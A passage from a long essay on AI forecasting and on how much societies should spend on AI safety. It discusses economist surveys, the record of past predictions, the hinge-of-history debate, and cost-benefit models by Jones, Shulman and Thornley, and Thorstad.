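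That would make the survey weak evidence against the views of someone like Dario Amodei, because most economists have not considered a world in which AI improves as fast as he expects. It is better evidence against the common belief that doubters haven't noticed how good AI is becoming, since most of these economists expected large advances by 2030 and still forecast ordinary growth.

### Which policies they support

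Karger and colleagues asked about six policies. The one most economists supported, at 72 percent, was retraining worth up to $25,000 a year for workers displaced from industries at high risk of automation. 62 percent supported more generous unemployment insurance for displaced workers. Only 37 percent supported a universal basic income of $1,000 a month, paid for by a 15 percent sales tax, and 14 percent supported a guaranteed job for any adult who wants one. Among the public, 57 percent supported the job guarantee and 48 percent the basic income.

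These differences have little to do with forecasts, because the public's growth forecasts are close to the economists'. Economists even predicted that the job guarantee would bring more people into the labour force than any other policy on the list. They predicted that better unemployment insurance would not affect growth or participation, but most supported it anyway, some because it would make society more stable.

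Participants did not say which policies they would support if AI progress turned out to be rapid. Several economists feared that rapid progress would overwhelm labour market programmes. Economists' support for retraining therefore shows that they favour modest preparation on their current forecast, but not that they think it would be enough in the 14 percent case of rapid progress.

### The record of earlier forecasts

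People have long predicted an imminent break in history. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces one such forecast to the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 he took the rate at which coal output doubled as evidence for a general "Law of Acceleration". He later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

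Adams got the date wrong, and he also used the wrong kind of curve. Something that doubles every ten years becomes enormous but never infinite. For a quantity to reach infinity by a particular year, each doubling has to take less time than the one before. If the first takes 40 years, the next 20, the next 10, and so on, infinitely many fit into 80 years. A curve like this can match the past well, but it is certain to fail because something always runs out before infinity.

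Modern forecasters still use such curves, but more carefully. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky cites a model of economic history that implies explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Its author warned that the model cannot fully account for a change as sudden as the industrial revolution and that people should read its projection loosely. Karnofsky treats it as a reason not to rule out rapid growth, and it can support little more than that.

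Sceptics have also trusted curves too much, and their predictions that growth will soon level off are forecasts that can be wrong. Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, argues that growth eventually levels off in an S-curve. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet adoption and expected adoption to stop at about 72 percent of people, though he warned that this figure was only notional. Adoption in the United States has since passed 90 percent.

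AI researchers have been too optimistic before, but for a shorter period than many people think. Karnofsky cites an Open Philanthropy review that found that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as something they might see within decades. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial "expert systems" for narrow tasks. So researchers have not always thought human-level AI was close, and the failed forecasts of the 1960s are weak evidence about forecasts that rest on sixty more years of research.

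More recently, experts have underestimated how fast AI would improve. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reported the forecasts of a panel that answers new questions about AI every month. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. Spread evenly over fifteen years, that is about 6 percent a year. AI helped prove one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, about a year after the forecast.

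AI came close to another of the panel's forecasts within weeks. In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the length of the longest programming tasks that AI would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The median expert's answer was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

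The panel has become more confident that AI will matter a great deal. Its members used a scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, that ranks technologies by their effect on society. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI's effect by 2040 would be comparable to that of electricity, 24 percent to that of agriculture, and 11 percent to that of the rise of humans. The last two figures add up to a 35 percent chance of a change at least as large as agriculture. The panel's median date for AGI, if it comes this century, was 2050, under a strict definition that requires AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

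A one-in-three chance of another agricultural revolution is hard to reconcile with growth of 2.5 percent. The panel and Karger's economists are different people, and some of the panel may be thinking of effects that GDP leaves out. But people also tend to answer a question about comparisons with agriculture more loosely than one about growth rates, so the growth forecasts are probably more carefully considered.

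Forecasts about AI's effects on society have more often been too fast than too slow. Toby Walsh's warning to taxi and truck drivers was early, and so were predictions that deepfakes would ruin an election in 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan's forecast that deepfakes would matter little held up well that year, as did businesses' own six-month plans for adopting AI. These are only a few cases, and someone else could choose different ones. Still, they fit the survey's main finding, because predicting what people will do with capable AI seems harder than accepting that it is coming.

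Some predictions are also easier to get right because they are vague. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades its own earlier predictions. It marked as correct a prediction that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American leaders on a major leaderboard. The Chinese model Kimi K3 took first place in July 2026, but only on a ranking for web development, as the report acknowledges.

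Expertise has not helped much with near-term forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to predict risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Accuracy on such questions is weak evidence of how reliable estimates of extinction risk are, and nobody can check those estimates in the same way. When specialists and superforecasters disagree about AI, neither group's record justifies ignoring the other.

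### Who gains from large claims

An AI company is worth more if investors believe its product will transform the economy. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes The Economist's suspicion that people make some of the grandest claims with "at least one eye on marketing". Warnings can also benefit businesses. The investor Marc Andreessen accused some people who warn about AI of wanting regulation because it would protect established companies from new competitors. Charities and researchers who work on AI risk also find it easier to raise money if the risk seems large.

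*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) makes this kind of argument about the Asilomar AI Principles themselves. The 2017 conference borrowed its location and method from a 1975 meeting, where about 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, discussed the dangers of combining DNA from different organisms. Scientists had already paused some experiments voluntarily. The meeting produced rules for containing new organisms in the laboratory, and in 1976 these became conditions for federal research funding.

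Blue and Hogan see two important differences between the meetings. The biologists worked mostly with public money, while people with a financial interest in AI organised and attended the AI conference. The biologists also discussed laboratory hazards they understood, while much of the AI conference concerned speculative dangers from machines that did not exist. Paul Berg, who organised the biologists' 1975 meeting, later warned that this way of making rules would fail once corporate scientists dominated a field.

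Critics objected that even the original method left the public to accept whatever the experts decided. Blue and Hogan conclude that the AI principles divert attention from well-documented harms, such as surveillance and discrimination, and help the industry shape its own regulation. They note that leading critics of AI, including the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, were missing from the conference.

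Gebru, Bender and two colleagues made a related complaint about the 2023 letter that asked for a pause. They said phrases such as "powerful digital minds" exaggerate what the software can do and make it seem responsible for harms that companies cause. The historian Lee Vinsel had already coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's claims about its technology but presents them as threats instead of promises. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna extended the argument in their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, which treats enthusiasts and people who predict doom as part of the same hype.

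The complaint about who took part is fair, but it is weak evidence that the Importance Principle is false. Blue and Hogan object that the principles assume superintelligence will arrive, but the Importance Principle is hedged with "could". Future dangers can also be real even if attention to them distracts from present ones.

A motive to exaggerate makes someone's word less reliable without making the claim false. If a company would call its product revolutionary whether or not it was, the announcement is no evidence either way, so the right response is to ignore it rather than believe the opposite. Evidence that outsiders can check is useful whoever produces it. OpenAI had a strong motive to exaggerate its result on the Erdős conjecture, but outsiders checked the proof.

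Karger's survey shows what people with a stake in AI forecast when they have less to gain. Just over half of its AI experts worked for AI companies, yet the AI experts' median growth forecast up to 2030 was 2.5 percent, the same as the economists'. Open Philanthropy, which had funded work on AI risk for years, paid for the survey, yet the results gave little support to the most dramatic forecasts. If funding or employment decided people's answers, both results should have been more dramatic.

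Sceptics have incentives too. Andreessen invests in AI companies, which might face fewer rules if politicians stopped worrying. A scholar known for debunking AI would lose standing if it transformed the economy, and many workers would prefer to hear that their skills are safe. Bets like the one between Moll and MacAskill are attractive partly because they make it costly for either side to overstate its view.

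### Whether this time is special

Like Adams, people in many periods have believed that they lived near a turning point, and most of them must have been wrong about how their own time compared with all others. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that we live "during the hinge of history". MacAskill (2020) tested that claim in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* and found it quite unlikely.

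He first made it more precise. He defined a time as influential if a given amount of money or effort, spent directly, would do much more expected good at that time than at others. The comparison matters because altruists can also invest their money and spend it later. Money that earns 5 percent a year above inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so spending it now makes sense only if today's opportunities are unusually good.

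MacAskill's main argument starts from the number of people who might ever live. If humanity settles a small part of the galaxy, a trillion trillion people could be yet to come. Before looking at any evidence, the chance that you are among the million most influential would then be one in a million trillion. He also argues that influence has grown over time as people have learned more. An educated European in 1600 could not have known how long the future might be or how to improve it, and people in a few centuries may say the same about us.

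Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, points out that the first argument depends on the trillion trillion people existing, whereas Parfit thought this time was decisive because humanity might not survive it. If the 7.7 billion people alive now are the last, a million people are one in 7,700 of them. A 10 percent chance of that makes the overall chance of being among the most influential million at least one in 77,000. That is still small, but about thirteen trillion times MacAskill's figure.

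Mogensen also doubts that influence has been growing. People in the past shaped everything that came later, including the values and knowledge we now have. MacAskill can rank them as less influential than us only by counting some of their influence as investment instead of direct spending, and Mogensen finds no clear line between the two. This is a serious problem for the second argument, but if later people will know much more about how to help, that is still a reason to leave them some resources.

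Karnofsky accepts that his "most important century" thesis faces a burden of proof, but thinks it is much lighter than MacAskill's figure suggests. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, a randomly chosen century has less than one chance in 10 million of being the most important. But if people will launch a stable civilisation across the galaxy sometime in the next 100,000 years, each of those thousand centuries has about one chance in a thousand of being the most important for the launch.

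His own estimate is 15 to 30 percent. To raise the probability from one in a thousand to 20 percent, the evidence has to be about 250 times as likely if this is the most important century as it would be if it isn't. If the starting probability is one in 10 million, the evidence has to be about 2.5 million times as likely. Evidence can be strong enough to overcome such tiny odds, as when a lottery winner reads the numbers on the ticket, but forecasts of AI are not that clear.

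Karnofsky adds that the present is already unusual. The world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, and it cannot keep growing at the current rate for more than about another 80 centuries. According to *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, MacAskill has some sympathy for this argument but thinks it implies only that the most important time may come within the next few thousand years. Fast change could even reduce people's influence, because it makes planning harder. Both replies are convincing.

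The burden is far lighter for the more modest claim that AGI will arrive in the next few decades. Karnofsky relies here on an old puzzle about how to predict something that has never happened. If people have tried and failed for *n* years, a simple rule puts the chance that they succeed in the next *m* years at

*m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

Researchers had been trying to build AI for about 65 years when Karnofsky wrote in 2021, so the rule gives an 18.5 percent chance of success by 2036. If they had been failing for 10,000 years, it would give 0.15 percent. Open Philanthropy's more careful version, which uses no information about how good AI has become, has a best guess of 8 percent by 2036, 13 percent by 2060 and 20 percent by 2100.

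Karnofsky's own estimate was about 50 percent by 2060. Raising 13 percent to 50 requires only evidence about actual progress that is about seven times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. The advances of 2026 could plausibly be evidence that strong, though they are weaker evidence about how AGI would change the world.

The Importance Principle depends even less on arguments about special times, because it does not require this century to be more important than every other. Agriculture and industry each transformed human life within the last 10,000 years or so, which implies about a 2 percent chance of such a change per century if they are spread evenly. Someone who expects a third one soon has to explain why, but the starting probability is far higher than one in a million trillion.

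Karnofsky's last reply is that some people will live in the most important century, and a rule that always led them to deny it would be dangerous. That is true, but a low starting probability is different, because enough evidence can overcome it. He also recognises that many people throughout history have claimed that their own cause had enormous stakes, and that most of them had to be wrong. He advises comparing the arguments, which is sensible but difficult for anyone who has spent years on one of the causes.

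### Disagreements that are not technical

Fisher and Severini argue that much of the dispute over AI's future concerns history and philosophy, so technical expertise cannot settle it. They call people who expect advanced AI to transform society "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics", and they divide each camp by how certain its members are. Kurzweil, a strong transformationalist, considers the transformation inevitable. Nick Bostrom, a weak one, considers it likely. Modis, a weak skeptic, makes the same kind of long-range prediction as Kurzweil but draws a different curve. The philosopher Margaret Boden, a strong skeptic, doubts that such predictions are worth making.

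Surveys have the same problem. Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's reasoning and relied on polls of AI researchers, but about 68 percent of the participants came from conferences the pollsters had run. Fisher and Severini suspect that many of them already shared Kurzweil's assumptions. If so, an average of their opinions can look like independent evidence for an idea they got from each other.

Fisher and Severini reduce the dispute to three questions that, in their view, science cannot answer. One is whether a machine can be intelligent and whether anyone could tell. This matters a great deal to philosophers of mind, but much less for forecasting AI's effects. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be just as valid if the system that helped find it understood nothing, and a paralegal can lose a job to a machine that has no mind.

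The choice of time frame matters more. American income per person has grown at a steady rate of about 2 percent a year for 150 years, but world economic growth has sped up enormously over the past 10,000. An economist who starts from the shorter record needs strong evidence to forecast 10 percent growth, while one who starts from the longer record may question whether growth will stay at 2 percent. Both have read the data correctly, and they cannot use a benchmark result to decide which record to start from. Daron Acemoglu avoids the problem by forecasting no more than ten years ahead, so his forecast cannot rule out a large change in year fifteen.

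Their remaining question is whether innovation will accelerate, continue at a steady pace or stagnate. They argue that progress will slow if bottlenecks multiply faster than new ideas can remove them. If ideas come faster, each will make the next one easier. They cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which means research effort must double in that time to keep progress constant.

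This question is more open to evidence than Fisher and Severini allow. In January 2025 they could still cite Acemoglu's argument that AI which learns from people will not do better than people. The mathematical results of 2026 have refuted the general form of that argument, and further measurements could show whether AI raises research productivity faster than problems get harder. However, measurements cannot supply the starting assumption, and people with different starting assumptions will need different amounts of evidence before they agree.

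Fisher and Severini think that transformationalists carry the heavier burden of proof, because they have to be right on all three questions. That is fair to Kurzweil, who claims certainty, but not to someone who gives a profound change only a one-in-five chance. A sceptic who is confident that it won't happen also needs an argument beyond the lack of precedent, since industrialisation had no precedent in 1750 either.

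They also warn that belief in AGI can help bring it about. Companies and governments that think AGI is inevitable have a strong reason to build it before their rivals do, and their investment makes it more likely. An exaggerated forecast could therefore come true partly because powerful people believed it. A forecast meant to warn people about a race to build AGI could also speed up that race.

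## How much preparation the stakes justify

Even someone confident in a forecast can't decide how much to spend on preparation from the size of the danger alone. The stakes limit how much protection is worth. The right amount within that limit depends on tractability (how much the spending would reduce the danger), as Nate Soares argued in 2017, and on opportunity cost, the good the money would have done elsewhere. Spending a billion dollars to halve the chance of a deadly epidemic is a mistake if the same money would save more lives through road safety.

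### Jones's model

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by Charles Jones, the economist who wrote about weak links, starts with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk of an AI catastrophe is at least that high, so a similar sacrifice might make sense. Jones gives the comparison limited weight because the pandemic was short and nobody showed that 4 percent was the right amount.

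He relies more on the price governments already put on safety. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that price, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person.

In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction that lies some years ahead. They should keep spending on safety until another dollar of it is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies

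*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. Average consumption is $56,000 a year, so $10 million is about 180 years' worth. Jones then puts in figures that he considers low:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

For the United States, that is about $590 billion a year. An effectiveness of 0.01 means that 1 percent more spending would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.9999 percent. That effect seems small, but the 0.01 is a guess, and the 1.8 percent is a lower bound only if the guess is right.

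The full model lets effectiveness change with the amount spent, and it needs two more symbols. ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the share of the removable risk that people would eliminate by spending an entire year's GDP. T is the number of years until the danger arrives. For small amounts of spending, the best share of GDP is roughly

willingness to pay − 1/(ξT)

Willingness to pay is the largest share of one year's GDP that people would give up to eliminate all the removable risk. In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1 percent and half of it is removable. Life is valued at about 120 years of consumption instead of 180, because people will have less of their lives left when the danger arrives in ten years. Willingness to pay is therefore 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 60 percent. With ξ at 0.5 and T at 10, the second term is 20 percent, and subtracting it leaves 40 percent of GDP.

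That answer is far too high because the shortcut is inaccurate for large amounts. The more consumption people give up, the more they value what remains, and each additional dollar spent removes less risk. When Jones solves the model properly, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. If the risk is 0.5 percent, the shortcut gives 10 percent and the proper solution gives 8.3 percent.

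| Change from the baseline | Best spending per year (share of GDP) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
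| People also value one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The baseline budget adds up to more than a year and a half of GDP, and it lowers the risk only from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones's result therefore depends on lives being worth so much that even a weak and expensive remedy is worth buying. In slides from August 2025, Jones made the far more modest claim that spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or about $100 billion a year, is easy to justify.

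### When the best spending is zero

The same model sometimes recommends spending nothing. This happens, roughly, when

ξ × T × willingness to pay < 1

In the baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. It falls to 0.6 if money is only a fifth as effective, or if only 10 percent of the risk can be removed instead of 50 percent. It falls to 0.3 if the risk is 0.1 percent. In these three cases, people are better off consuming all their income and accepting the risk.

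Jones also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, such as a risk between 0 and 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was zero in 33 percent of the runs and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent, which leaves only about 2 percent of runs where a smaller budget was best. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they don't mean heavy spending has a two-in-three chance of being right.

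The model's lack of small budgets comes from the doubtful assumption that every extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining removable risk, which makes the first project barely better than the hundredth. In real programmes, a few early projects usually reduce much more risk per dollar than later ones. A few billion dollars could therefore be well spent even where the model's recommended budget is zero, and 15 percent of GDP could be wasteful even where it is the recommended budget.

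The model also assumes that AI will arrive and that safety spending never delays it. In earlier work, Jones asked what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year. Fairly cautious people should accept no more than about 2 percent if AI only makes them richer, but as much as 25 percent if it also halves death rates. Preparation that slows AI down would therefore delay any such benefits, and Jones's spending figures leave out that loss.

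### Whether anyone knows the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody knows the risk well enough to put it into such a formula. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, their July 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, considers how a forecaster might justify a number. A forecaster can't count past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, because no past event closely resembles extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI or of the people who govern it.

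That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

This disagreement is large enough to decide the result of Jones's model. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the experts' 3 percent is about 0.39 percent per decade. With Jones's other baseline figures, the best spending is then between 5 and 6 percent of GDP. The superforecasters' estimate is about 0.05 percent per decade, and the best spending is zero. Giving the two groups equal weight produces a risk of 0.22 percent, just below the 0.24 percent or so at which spending begins to pay. (Many experts expect the danger to be concentrated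 in the next few decades, which would raise both figures.)

A forecaster's record is little help in choosing between such estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical but never gives a probability below 1 percent. Telling them apart would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it and to take up forecasting.

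They conclude that governments should not use numbers that reasonable people can reject to justify restricting people's freedom, and should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They accept weaker evidence for less drastic measures, such as preparing for economic disruption.

Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for rare events can still be useful to policymakers, partly because forecasts let people see who has been right about AI's progress. This works for forecasts that come due within a few years, which Narayanan and Kapoor also favour, but it helps little with forecasts of extinction.

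The point that a government can't avoid relying on some estimate of the risk is harder to answer. A government that spends nothing is acting as if the risk were too low to matter, and it has no better evidence for that than others have for putting the risk at 3 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor argue convincingly that the estimates are worth little. But their conclusion is a much stronger argument against a ban, which places large burdens on particular people, than against a budget of $1 billion a year, which costs each American about $3.

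### Whether money can buy safety

The effect of spending on the risk is even less certain than the risk itself. Jones's baseline assumes that spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, but nobody has measured how much any amount of money reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe.

More detailed models have the same problem. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among improving its models, making them safer and serving customers. In the baseline, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent.

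Those reductions are far larger than Jones assumes. But the model assumes that safety research produces knowledge that makes later AI less dangerous, which a sceptic would question. Gan is more useful on what customers give up for safety. A laboratory can take the computing power for safety from customers, who lose services now, or from research on better models, which delays later services. Which option takes less from customers depends on how much they would gain from the finished technology.

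Even if safety research works, it might not be able to absorb the sums Jones has in mind. At $1 million a year per researcher, including computing, $100 billion would employ 100,000 people. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports an outside estimate from March 2026 that only 373 people worked full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The companies that responded called this too low but gave no figures of their own. Even if the true number is ten times as high, nobody could hire 100,000 competent researchers quickly. But the supply of researchers does not strictly limit spending, because money can also buy computing power, secure data centres and protective equipment for pandemics.

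Safety measures can also make each other less valuable. Carl Shulman, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and the Oxford philosopher Elliott Thornley give an example in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* (2024). An engineered disease has a 10 percent chance of escaping and, if it escapes, a 10 percent chance of ending civilisation, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would cut it by only another quarter of a point.

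### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley nevertheless think that governments spend far too little on preventing global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They reach this conclusion using only the standard methods that American agencies apply to road safety and pollution. Drawing on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the chance of such a catastrophe over a century at 10 percent from AI, 5 percent from nuclear war and 3 percent from engineered pandemics. On these estimates, an American has about a 1 percent risk of dying in one over the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

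They propose a package that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new diseases, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. It would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. Their most cautious calculation has four steps:

1. The package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points.
2. At least five in nine people would die in such a catastrophe, so the package saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
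3. At $7 million per life, the lowest value that the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The benefit might come only after ten years. Discounted at 7 percent a year, it is worth $646 billion today, about 1.6 times the cost.

About 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if future generations are given no weight. With figures that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

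The first step is the weakest. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine every way the decade might go, given what people now know, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That is plausible, but it is an intuition rather than a measurement. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and AI safety and governance would receive at most $10 billion.

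A much smaller reduction in risk would justify the AI part than would justify the whole package. At the same cautious values, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one in 65,000. It is easy to believe that the money would achieve that, though no one could prove it.

Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures imply that spending is about thirty times as effective as it is in Jones's baseline. Both can be right if countries fund the best projects first, because Shulman and Thornley estimate the price of specific measures, while Jones asks how much further a country should go once it has funded the most cost-effective ones. Together they make a good case for spending several billion dollars a year on AI safety and a much weaker one for spending several hundred billion.

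### Future generations and tiny probabilities

The stakes become much larger if people who might live in the future count too. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* estimates that destroying the Earth would then mean losing about 10^17 lives, ten million times the number of people alive today. On that estimate, almost any reduction in risk would justify almost any sacrifice. Shulman and Thornley consider this a flaw in the argument, at least as a guide for governments. A state that followed it might cut pensions and medical care to build sealed underground colonies, and voters would not tolerate that for long.

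*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) treats the harm from permanent ruin as infinite, so that any chance of ruin, however small, outweighs every possible gain and cost-benefit analysis no longer applies.

But appealing to infinite losses doesn't help us choose when every option carries some chance of them. Building AI might end civilisation, and so might giving up AI that could have stopped a pandemic. If both losses are infinite, the argument favours neither choice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare reasoning from infinite losses to Pascal's wager, which says people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice.

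The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that future people matter but argues that the usual estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are far too high. His paper *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) re-examines a proposal to spend $250 billion on preventing biological disasters. One version of the original calculation put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved, assuming humanity would otherwise survive for a million years.

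If humanity faces a 20 percent risk of extinction every century, preventing one disaster probably won't keep it alive for long, so the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. The cost rises further, to between $35,000 and $100,000, if the programme reduces the risk only in this century. Thorstad adds that the estimates assume a constant population of ten billion, when the population might fall.

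Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that a higher risk can make prevention less valuable. Suppose every century is equally good and has a 20 percent risk of extinction. Humanity can then expect four more centuries, and halving this century's risk adds half a century. If the risk is 2 percent, humanity can expect 49 more centuries. Halving this century's risk again adds half a century, though it improves the chance of survival by one percentage point instead of ten.

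The value can still be enormous if the present is unusually dangerous and later centuries will be safe. Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis and finds little support for it. Someone who considers AI the main danger might say that people only have to learn to control it once, but would need to explain why no later technology will be as dangerous.

Thorstad's argument also still depends partly on tiny probabilities. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* cites an estimate that 10^52 people could live good lives in the future. With that many lives at stake, even a one-in-a-million chance that later centuries will be safe makes prevention immensely valuable. The dispute therefore depends on whether such small chances should determine what we do, which mathematics cannot settle.

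Thorstad's criticisms barely affect Jones's baseline or Shulman and Thornley's calculation, because both can count only people alive today, so governments can mostly avoid the question. Even if all other dangers added up to a 20 percent risk per century, someone with 40 years left would lose only about 4 percent of their expected remaining life.

High risk may also discourage people from acting. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) finds that a greater danger of extinction makes people more impatient, since they are less likely to live to benefit from any investment. That weakens their incentive to invest even in preventing extinction. This could help explain why societies spend so little on reducing such risks, but it does not show that they are right to spend so little.

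### Other uses of the money

A programme can pass a cost-benefit test and still be a poor use of money. A reader raised this objection to Jones's argument in a comment on Impatient_Longtermist's *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025), a blog post about Jones's paper. Jones values a life at $10 million. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on bed nets could prevent one death from malaria, so $10 million spent on them would save about 2,000 people.

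The comparison is less lopsided when it counts everyone in the world instead of only Americans. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, their $400 billion package saves at least 5 million lives on average, at a cost of up to $80,000 each. Bed nets still save a life for about one-sixteenth of that. To match them, the $10 billion for AI would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.04 percentage points, or one in 2,500, which is far more than the one in 65,000 needed to pass the American test.

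Whether spending on AI safety is worthwhile depends partly on whose money it is. A government deciding how to protect its own citizens will compare AI safety with better roads and cleaner air, which often cost millions of dollars per life saved. A donor who can help anyone has to compare it with bed nets, which save lives for far less, and so needs to be more confident that the money will work. Someone who gives weight to future generations can justify spending with a lower chance of success, but has to answer Thorstad's arguments.

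### Job loss and damage to institutions

Most of the harms people expect from AI fall far short of extinction, and putting a price on human life doesn't help to value them. The economists who gave rapid AI progress a 14 percent chance expected it to push roughly 10 million Americans out of the workforce by 2050. If each of those workers lost $300,000 in earnings, the total would be $3 trillion, and the expected loss would be $420 billion. By comparison, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death for every American is worth about $33 trillion at $10 million per life. Job loss on this scale could not justify anything like the spending in Jones's baseline.

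The loss to the country as a whole would be even less than $420 billion, because some of the workers' lost income would go to shareholders, or to customers through lower prices. The argument for helping displaced workers is therefore largely about fairness, which a simple sum of costs and benefits does not measure.

Spending on job loss should be much smaller than Jones's figures, but governments could learn far more about whether it works, because they can test it in trials and nobody can run such trials on extinction. A state could offer retraining by lottery to 5,000 people who had lost their jobs, then compare their pay three years later with that of people who missed out. If a $25,000 course raises someone's pay by $3,000 a year, it pays for itself in less than nine years.

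Severe disasters that most people survive lie in between. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics this bad have happened about once a century, so this calculation doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. A similar calculation for AI-enabled cyberattacks would rely on a shorter record but would still be less speculative than an estimate of extinction risk.

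Damage to institutions is the hardest to price, because nobody buys or sells trust in the courts. Officials could ask people what they would pay to protect that trust. American officials have done something similar, for instance by counting what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would pay an average of $20 a year each to keep courts and the press trustworthy, that would justify spending up to $6.6 billion a year.

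Answers to such questions depend heavily on how they are asked. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley describe, the share of people who considered extinction uniquely bad rose from 23 to 50 percent when the researchers prompted them to think about the long term. Besides a price, the calculation would need an estimate of how much damage a programme would prevent, which is unclear because Hartzog and Silbey do not measure the damage. If the damage became permanent, as in gradual disempowerment, both the stakes and the uncertainty would again approach those of extinction.

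### Current spending on AI safety

Charitable funding is the easiest part of this preparation to count. The main donors listed in *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, gave about $550 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for roughly $1 billion of the 2026 figure, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy for $350 million and the OpenAI Foundation for $250 million. Many of these numbers are guesses based on public statements, and some grants appear twice because one fund gives money to another.

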